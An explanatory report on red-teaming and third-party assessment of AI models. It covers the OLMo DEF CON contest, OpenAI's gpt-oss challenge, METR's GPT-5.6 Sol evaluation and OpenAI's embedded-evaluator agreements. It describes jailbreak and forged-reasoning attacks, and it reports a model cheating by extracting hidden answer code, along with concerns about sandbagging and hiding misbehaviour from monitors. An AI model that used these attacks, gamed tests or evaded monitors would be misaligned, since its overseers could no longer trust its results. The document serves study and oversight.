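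Findings also need to reach people who can act on them. The DEF CON data lacks vendor labels, which makes it hard for outside readers to trace a failure to the company responsible. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and sent the full set to the British and American government institutes, but published only 95 attacks, all on one open model.

If the bank wants its customers to compete at breaking the chatbot, it should hold the contest on the test copy before launch. It also needs the model's developer to agree beforehand to receive the results.

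## Whether crowdsourced testing works for open models

Suppose the bank downloads an open model to replace its rented one. Anyone can run and alter an open model because its developer has published the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The bank would then have no developer to fix problems for it, so it would depend more on what outsiders have learned about the model.

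Two large public exercises have tested open models: a competition on a model called OLMo at DEF CON in 2024, and an online challenge that OpenAI ran on its gpt-oss-20b model in 2025. Each brought in hundreds of entries, but that number doesn't show whether the exercise worked. Five questions are more useful:

1. Did the crowd find flaws that the developer didn't already know about?
2. Were the flaws systematic, or only isolated bad replies?
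3. Were they important to anyone who uses the model?
4. Could the organisers afford the time it took to sort the reports?
5. Did anyone fix anything as a result?

### The OLMo exercise

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes OLMo's training data and code as well as its weights. For the DEF CON event, the organisers wrote a model card (the document on what a model is for and how well it performs) with claims that they knew OLMo couldn't live up to. On 9 August 2024, they jokingly told a packed room of hackers that nobody there would find any flaws in the model.

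Over the next two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money, according to McGregor and colleagues, some of whom were judges. The judges came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a non-profit that studies safety. Volunteers took the contestants' side and helped them improve rejected reports.

The judges used three criteria: significance (whether the problem mattered), evidence (whether the data supported the claim) and consistency (whether the behaviour violated the model card). A contestant quoted one claim from the card, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. To contradict that claim, a contestant had to find a kind of question that the model refused much less often, because a single offensive reply is compatible with a 95% refusal rate.

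The model card also claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that its guard model, WildGuard, blocked harmful ones. Contestants could therefore have reported almost any kind of failure, but the vast majority tried to get harmful content past WildGuard.

To save time, the judges first checked whether a flaw looked significant and only then examined the evidence. They sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the contestant had shown only one example of a known type of failure. Many contestants were used to software security, where one working attack is enough.

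During the first day, the judges introduced two bounties: $50 for an interesting failure on a single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. The smaller bounty kept people interested, but it also encouraged them to mass-produce jailbreaks. From the end of that day, the judges paid for a jailbreak only as part of a more general failure, at the $500 level.

The event's software recorded every prompt and reply, so contestants couldn't hide the attempts that failed. Spot checks of these records exposed several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data. The software didn't let contestants label replies as safe or unsafe, a feature that McGregor and colleagues consider the most valuable one to add. The automated scorers caused more confusion than benefit.

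While processing the reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in the permissive way described at the start, so that WildGuard prompted OLMo to refuse rather than blocking the reply itself. Some of the successful jailbreaks may have depended on this setting, which contestants couldn't see even though OLMo is one of the most open models.

### A security engineer and a policy researcher

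McGregor and colleagues contrast two contestants. One, a security engineer, started with single-prompt jailbreaks. He was frustrated when the judges rejected them, and again when the judges excluded jailbreaks from the $50 bounties that had kept him going. After several conversations with the judges, he produced evidence of more general failures and won two $500 bounties, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid out.

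The other, a policy researcher who had also tested neural networks, noticed that the model card implied OLMo could give legal advice. He showed that it readily did so and sometimes made up the law. He appears to be Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, who won the grand prize for the best single submission with the same finding. CSET published his account, *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

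By his account, he also began with a jailbreak, which makes the contrast less clear. The jailbreak used several languages to get an answer about biological terrorism, and it earned him his first bounty after he added some statistics. The organisers then required reports in English because the judges had trouble grading replies in other languages. This made judging manageable but excluded a kind of failure that could affect many of the model's users.

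At first, Shea-Blymyer didn't understand how a flaw differed from a vulnerability. An organiser pointed him to the paper by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, and he concluded that he should attack the claims on the model card instead of the model. He looked for a use the card allowed that could hurt someone, and remembered the lawyers who had relied on invented cases.

His first idea was to get OLMo to agree with common misunderstandings of the law. This worked, but he had to read each reply closely to decide whether it was wrong. He then asked about laws that didn't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". Any summary OLMo gave of such a bill had to be false, so scoring was easy. He submitted eight prompts with a success rate for each, wrote 12 more when the judges asked for 20, and won.

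The organisers changed the model card in response. McGregor and colleagues say the change explicitly ruled out legal advice, while Shea-Blymyer describes a softer warning that the model may accidentally give professional advice and is not meant to replace qualified professionals. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the contestants hadn't seen, so the finding was partly about a gap between the two documents.

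McGregor and colleagues think the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. That seems optimistic, because OLMo would still summarise an invented bill, and a lawyer who used it through another company's product might never see the model card.

McGregor and colleagues also observe that developers usually claim a model is suitable for everything, then rule out uses one at a time as people find problems. Developers could instead list the uses for which they have evidence of safety and treat all others as unsupported. The researchers expect a mixture of the two approaches to work best. A bank can manage the second, stricter approach more easily than a developer because it knows what its chatbot is for.

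Both contestants improved because someone talked to them. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without this in-person help. An online event with thousands of participants can't easily offer it.

### OpenAI's challenge on gpt-oss-20b

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It published their weights but not their training data. The same day, it launched a challenge on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to find new safety problems in the smaller model. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported a prize fund of $500,000, 50 times the size of the OLMo fund.

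Teams had three weeks to submit up to five problems each, with enough detail for others to reproduce them. OpenAI was interested in subtle failures such as deception and reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A panel from several AI laboratories, including OpenAI, judged how severe, widespread, new and reproducible each problem was. Teams also earned credit for sharing their tools.

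The challenge attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich. ndurner, a contestant who received an honourable mention, also reported more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Fifteen teams, some prize-winners and some honourable mentions, presented their work at a closing workshop.

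In ndurner's favorite entry, Charles Ye and Jasmine C. got the model to break its rules with text that imitated its own reasoning about policy. They then examined the model's internal activity and found that it represented the fake reasoning much like its real reasoning. The attack also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model.

Several teams turned their work into papers. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a systematic testing tool and describes five types of failure in gpt-oss-20b. Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI systems, announced that its entry was among the top ten. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper with the same title as that entry, compares attacks on the model alone with attacks on an agent built around it. It uses 38 harmful goals from an existing public collection, all of which the model refused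 when asked directly. Because the goals were already known, the tests could reveal new routes to harm but not new kinds of harm. They also used the model's lowest reasoning setting, which may have made it easier to attack.

*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) appeared two days after the launch, before there were any results to assess. Weedon praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders but criticised the challenge's design. OpenAI asked for new problems without making clear which problems it already knew about or what it had done about them. The challenge also gave little attention to familiar harms, such as misinformation and chatbots that foster unhealthy attachment. Weedon warned that the exercise could become "accountability theater" unless OpenAI disclosed how it chose which risks to address and whether the findings led to real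 changes or "merely documentation".

### What the experts tested

OpenAI also had specialists test the gpt-oss family before release. Unlike the crowd, they assessed how dangerous the model could become if a capable attacker retrained it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff played the part of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the gpt-oss models, for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They then trained it further in computer hacking and in biology with web browsing.

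The retrained model still performed worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. It did well on written questions about biology but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was slightly more capable in biology than the best open models of the time, but Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

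Three outside reviewers checked the method: SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models; and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent.

METR submitted 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. One urgent recommendation was to check ProtocolQA, a test in which models look for errors in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it could largely determine whether a model counted as High risk. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

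METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's answer about the High level itself. It had asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for that level and justify them. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but didn't reveal them.

For this review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with an earlier draft of the research paper, but it says its conclusions didn't change.

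The experts and the crowd tested different models for different problems, so they were not competitors. The experts had one clear advantage in timing: OpenAI could still have cancelled the release because of their results, whereas the public challenge began on the day the weights came out.

### What openness changes

Open weights make a tester's work easier. She can run the model on her own computer, where the developer can't close her account or change the model halfway through the test. Many laptops with 16 GB of memory can run gpt-oss-20b. She can also look inside the model, as Ye and his partner did, and use attacks that rely on its internal calculations.

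A tester's work on an open model is also easier to reproduce. If she publishes her prompts, settings and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), another tester can rerun the experiment on the same weights years later. If she used a hosted model, that version may no longer exist.

The DEF CON event made little use of these advantages. Most contestants used a web page to send prompts to a hosted copy of OLMo, much as they would have tested a closed model. Shea-Blymyer found the page slow, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that contestants lacked tools for methods that use the weights.

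Openness also changes which flaws matter. A criminal who downloads a model doesn't need a jailbreak, because he can retrain the model to stop refusing or download one of the "uncensored" versions that other people have already published of many open models. Jailbreaks matter more when someone else controls the model. If a bank builds its chatbot on gpt-oss-20b, for example, its customers can type messages but can't alter the weights. In other cases, false answers and hidden misbehaviour are probably more important than jailbreaks, because they can harm people who trust the model.

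The main disadvantage is that nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI acknowledges on the model card that after release it can't add safeguards or withdraw access. There are still several ways to respond to a flaw, but each of them leaves some people exposed:

| Response | Who can do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Release a corrected model | The original developer | Old copies keep the flaw |
| Retrain a downloaded copy | Anyone with the skill and computing power | Other copies stay the same, and retraining may cause new faults |
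| Add a guard model or restrict the model's access to data | Each company that builds a product on the model | Anyone can run the model without these protections |
| Block the attack on a hosting service | The company that runs the service | The attack still works on copies elsewhere |
| Add a warning to the model card | The original developer | The model behaves as before |

Altered versions also make it harder to tell who should fix a flaw. If a small company retrains gpt-oss-20b for customer service and the bank uses the result, a flaw could come from OpenAI's training, the small company's training or the bank's instructions. OpenAI can't repair the small company's version and may not know it exists, and the small company may have closed by the time someone reports the flaw. The bank should therefore decide who will maintain its copy before launching the chatbot.

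Downloaded copies also make it harder to decide when to publish an attack, because the attack will keep working on any copy that nobody protects. Closed models can be exposed as well, as the forged-reasoning attack shows. But many companies that use an open model can learn about its flaws only from public reports.

### Novelty, importance and the cost of sorting reports

The crowds found new attacks, but most exploited known types of weakness. At DEF CON, contestants discovered a collection of jailbreaks that the Allen Institute's safety programme hadn't accounted for. In the gpt-oss challenge, the forged-reasoning attack made the model ignore instructions that should have taken priority over the user's. OpenAI had already measured that general weakness. In one test on the model card, gpt-oss-20b resisted 64% of users' attempts to override such instructions, compared with 92% for o4-mini.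 Ye and his partner contributed a new method and a plausible explanation of why it worked, which is more useful than another example of the weakness.

The best findings were also systematic. Shea-Blymyer's 20 prompts supported a claim about a whole class of uses, and the forged-reasoning attack worked on a second model. But many of the OLMo reports were not systematic, and the judges in OpenAI's challenge missed at least one serious error. They gave ndurner's entry an honourable mention, but he later published a correction explaining that he had used the wrong baseline in one experiment. With the right baseline, a change in how often the model complied went in the opposite direction. He found the mistake himself and published the materials needed to repeat the work.

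Claims about averages can also mislead. Suppose a model refuses 95% of toxic questions about every minority group, and a contestant asks 20 questions about each of ten groups. There is about a 95% chance that the measured refusal rate for at least one group will be 90% or lower through luck alone. A contestant who reports only that group will appear to have found a systematic flaw.

Weedon's complaint about importance has some force. OpenAI's model card shows that gpt-oss-20b, without web access, gave wrong answers to 91% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge. Small models often do badly on such tests, and OpenAI expected this result. For a bank that wants accurate answers about fees, these errors could matter more than a rare case of deception. A challenge that rewards novelty gives nobody a reason to work on a known problem like this. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it didn't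 need to pay outsiders to find a problem it had already measured, but paying them to find a remedy would have been worthwhile.

The organisers of both events managed to sort the reports, but it took considerable work. At DEF CON, they paid an average of $37 per report, but each report that passed the first check needed what McGregor and colleagues call a "mini-peer review". The judges also ran a help desk. They were able to assess every report, probably in part because the contestants had similar backgrounds. Reports from doctors or farmers would have required more specialists. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

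The gpt-oss judges had a larger task. If all 600 entries had contained five problems, the judges would have had 3,000 to check. At half an hour each, that would have taken 1,500 hours, and the plan allowed 16 days for judging. The real number was probably lower, but errors could still easily have got through.

### Whether any finding changed a later model

The clearest change from either event is the new wording on OLMo's model card. McGregor and colleagues also wrote that the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard "will benefit" from the reports. That statement of intent doesn't show that the later versions resisted the same attacks.

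OpenAI's challenge is most closely linked to an automated attacker that the company announced in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained this program against a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and finished their original task. As each side improved, the other had to improve too. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to help train GPT-5.6.

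GPT-Red learned to forge the target's reasoning, the same kind of attack as Ye and his partner's. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues say they discovered it independently and cite "Ye et al., 2026" as concurrent work, probably by the same Ye. If so, a contestant found a weakness that affects a wide range of models and also appeared in OpenAI's largest safety training run, which would be good evidence that the crowd found something important.

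It would not be evidence that the challenge led to the fix, because OpenAI attributes the discovery to its own program. There is also no established link between the challenge and gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety models that OpenAI built on gpt-oss. So it remains unproven that a finding from the OLMo exercise or the gpt-oss challenge changed any later model.

Crowdsourced attacks can still be useful for testing later models after a competition ends. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on human-written attacks from the 2025 hidden-instruction competition described earlier. The model resisted all of them, and the one recorded success was a scoring error. This is a modest achievement because the attacks were old by then.

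### The missing control group

Neither event compared the crowd with a few specialists or an automated attacker given the same model, money and time. The crowd may have done better than these alternatives, but a small team of experienced testers might have found the same flaws quickly.

Differences in instructions also make it harder to judge the crowd's contribution. At DEF CON, the organisers gave contestants a short rubric and little other direction, then changed the rules after the first day. OpenAI provided a list of topics. In their 2026 experiments with an automated attacker, Feffer and colleagues found that instructions naming a harm very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. If people respond similarly, different results at two events could come from the instructions as much as from the participants. Feffer and colleagues argue that organisers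 should publish their instructions because nobody can interpret the results properly without them.

*GPT-Red* includes the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the competition on hidden instructions and had AI models replace the human attacks with new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, did about as well as the human contestants with a single attempt and no practice on the target. GPT-Red, which could practise, did much better. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on a closed model, with scenarios and goals that people had already written. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

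A fairer trial would give a crowd, a small expert team and an automated attacker the same instructions and the same total budget, including the cost of sorting their reports. Judges would assess the reports without knowing which group produced them, and count the distinct systematic flaws that the developer hadn't known about. They would then check which of those flaws remained in the next version. An open model would suit this trial well, because all three groups could test identical copies and other researchers could repeat the work.

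## Independent assessment of a developer's models

If the bank keeps its rented model, it can test its own chatbot as often as it likes, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's safety tests found. It has to trust the developer or rely on a third-party assessment, meaning testing or review by a body that neither develops nor sells the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) states that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. How much an assessor can help them judge those claims depends on what it can examine and what it may publish.

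### How a developer arranges an assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that the company invites outside organisations to do, and includes excerpts from its contracts with assessors. In an independent evaluation, the assessor applies its own tests to a question such as whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. In a methodology review, the assessor checks the developer's tests, as METR did for gpt-oss. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks and judge, for example, how much it would help a novice in biology.

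The assessor signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the published excerpts define confidential information broadly. It includes any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the assessor wants to publish, that version's outputs, and whatever the assessor discovered by using it. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. The assessor may use its results for non-commercial research if OpenAI first approves the text in writing.

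Read literally, this means that a product's launch doesn't allow an assessor to publish everything it learned beforehand, because the version it tested may never have gone on sale. One of the excerpts is more generous, since it ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except those covering trade secrets, and exempts research on publicly available versions. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a particular assessor may have different terms.

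Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reported that the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before a launch was more than three weeks, and another reported more than two. A few weeks is not long for a model that people can use for almost anything, given that the bank's five testers had two weeks for a single chatbot with a narrow purpose.

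OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results.

The Future of Life Institute's survey listed several ways to handle the publication of evaluators' findings, including letting evaluators publish without approval once the model is released, letting them publish after a company review, and committing in advance to publish their report in full. OpenAI's 2025 terms take the second approach, with the company reviewing each publication for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Reviewing for accuracy can catch mistakes, but it also gives the developer a chance to dispute the evaluators' interpretation.

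### Levels of access

By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that are public or ready for release, and it allows deeper access when the question requires it. What an assessor can reasonably conclude changes with each kind of access:

| Access | What an assessor can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary user can get it to do | What the model could do without safeguards |
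| The version planned for launch | Whether its safeguards resist the assessor's attacks | Whether the developer will change them before the launch |
| A version with fewer safeguards | What an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards | How difficult that would be |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it planned to cheat or noticed that it was in a test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
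| The weights | How dangerous the model becomes after retraining, and what happens inside it | What its original training rewarded |
| Training data, earlier versions and records | When a behaviour appeared and whether training encouraged it | Whether the records leave anything out |
| Staff, code and internal messages | Whether the company follows its own documents | Anything the staff don't know or won't discuss |

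The findings of an independent assessment may not apply to a released model if the assessors tested a different version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have addressed an issue with GPT-5.5's safeguards and said its own outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed this. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, so it could not verify the claim. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The institute's other tests could still show the model's capabilities, but not whether the final safeguards worked.

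When a model fails a test of dangerous knowledge, reading its reasoning helps the assessor tell whether it lacked the knowledge or was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), since the answers can look identical. OpenAI gave several of GPT-5's assessors direct access to the model's reasoning for this purpose.

An assessor needs a lot of computing power and expertise to make full use of access to a model's weights. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss partly because few organisations outside the major AI companies could have run the retraining experiments themselves.

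An assessor with good access can still test badly. In 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI advised evaluators to report which safeguards they tested, how they drew out the behaviour, how much effort they allowed and which harness they used. A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. A standard harness makes comparisons fairer but can understate a model's abilities. Readers told that a model "could not" complete an attack should therefore check the method, effort and harness behind that result.

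Assessors also need to keep their test questions private. A developer that sees the questions may train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and a good score will then mean very little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need privacy and considers how cryptography and special hardware could provide it.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one way to run a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer never sees the assessor's questions and the assessor never sees the model's weights. It uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the cloud company running the machine can't read. An enclave ordinarily protects one user from that company. Here the developer and the assessor don't fully trust each other, so they first agree on open-source code, and the enclave runs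 only that code. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in one such evaluation, which used private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The method suits a fixed list of questions, but it wouldn't help an assessor who needs to interview an engineer.

### Who the assessors are

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, have an advantage over private assessors because they are government bodies and don't depend on developers' fees. However, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. A government institute that tests by agreement can ask to test the final safeguards but can't require the developer to allow it.

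METR and Transluce are non-profits. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI models can complete, and Transluce builds tools for studying what models do. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

Commercial firms also do this work, including Irregular, whose test environments were involved in several of the summer's incidents, and Goodfire, which examines models' internal activity to explain their behaviour. Such firms may have better equipment than a small charity, but they want developers to hire them again.

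Few organisations can do this work, and they often assess several competing developers. By the end of 2024, Apollo Research was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft, according to its *18 Month Update* (2024). An assessor in that position can compare companies, but it could lose a large part of its access if it argues with one of them.

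### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access through a programming interface to the final model, to a version without guardrails and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR also received written answers to questions about OpenAI's safety practices, but not the model's weights.

METR set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result then depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

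| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

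METR still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own measurements.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed its model cheating, because a company that catches cheating might also catch something worse. This argument works only if more dangerous behaviour is no better hidden than the cheating. METR warned that it could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional test before launch can't show whether a model behaves better or has become better at hiding its misbehaviour, and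 that finding out requires deep access to the company's systems.

METR also disclosed that, under its contract, OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. Even so, METR advised readers not to treat the assessment as "robust formal oversight".

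Apollo Research assessed the same model for deception and sabotage. Its *Scheming research* page reports, as the main finding, no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. This finding is comparative, so if the earlier models were risky, this one could be equally risky and the finding would still hold.

### Whether companies act on the findings

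An assessment improves safety only if someone uses it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 18 November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies and governments had responded to outside assessments.

Researchers collected 449 reports on leading AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

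For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of the 40 led to binding action.

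The 86% figure may overstate how many risks companies ignored, because a company that fixed a fault without crediting the assessor would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share without any response would fall to 43%. Some findings may also have been wrong or have concerned a model about to be retired.

The sample also leaves out reports that never became public. It would miss cases where an assessor privately warned a developer before a launch and the developer fixed the problem, and cases where a developer rejected a serious private warning. It's hard to guess which is more common.

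The study is much stronger evidence that the public can't check whether reported flaws have been repaired. A bank that reads about a dangerous flaw in a model it rents usually won't find a statement linking a repair to that report. Developers could easily provide one. OpenAI did much the same for the recommendations in the gpt-oss review, although most of those concerned its test methods rather than flaws in a model.

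Casper and his colleagues also compare AI assessors with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A rule requiring developers to answer each serious finding within a fixed time would be a modest first step, since they could still reply that they disagreed.

### Promises of access like an employee's

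Outsiders who can only use a model through its programming interface can't read the company's incident reports or ask an engineer why a test looks odd. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had more access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent two days on site at OpenAI, and four more on later visits. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

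In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Embedding outside evaluators in a company could help address the problem METR described in June. They could see whether training had stopped a model's bad behaviour or the behaviour had only stopped triggering the monitors, and they could learn what questions to ask. But the longer outsiders work beside a company's staff, the more they may come to share its assumptions, which is also a problem with in-house testing.

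### The dismissals at OpenAI

Closer contact also raises the question of what employees may tell outsiders. On 8 October 2026, the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang announced that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

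Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the dismissals would make remaining staff afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups. In an open letter to OpenAI's leadership and oversight committees, the three asked the company to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

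OpenAI's account is very different. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

On 9 October, OpenAI added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. In the statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and didn't say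 publicly what the further breach was.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't fairly publish about former employees. Or it may have enforced its rules more strictly against people whose warnings were unwelcome. Either way, the dispute shows why an assessment contract should state what each employee may share and whom to ask when the answer is unclear. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The company replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

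### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced the contracts on 16 November and named four organisations, including METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols, including ones for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Depending on the assessment, the outside assessors can use earlier versions of a model, source code, training data and monitoring records, and talk to the researchers responsible.

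| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Apollo can't freely publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
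| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Outside reviewers may also test the systems a developer uses to monitor its own AI agents.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion in training, tests and the models' everyday use inside the company, and check whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess.

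OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This restriction is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or guessing, but it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may tell readers and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

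Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December. They will see a handful of models (at least one of them internal), selected safety tests and a large number of past test transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of its foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", but it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

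Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn of problems nobody had thought to mention. Under Apollo's terms, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list.

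OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

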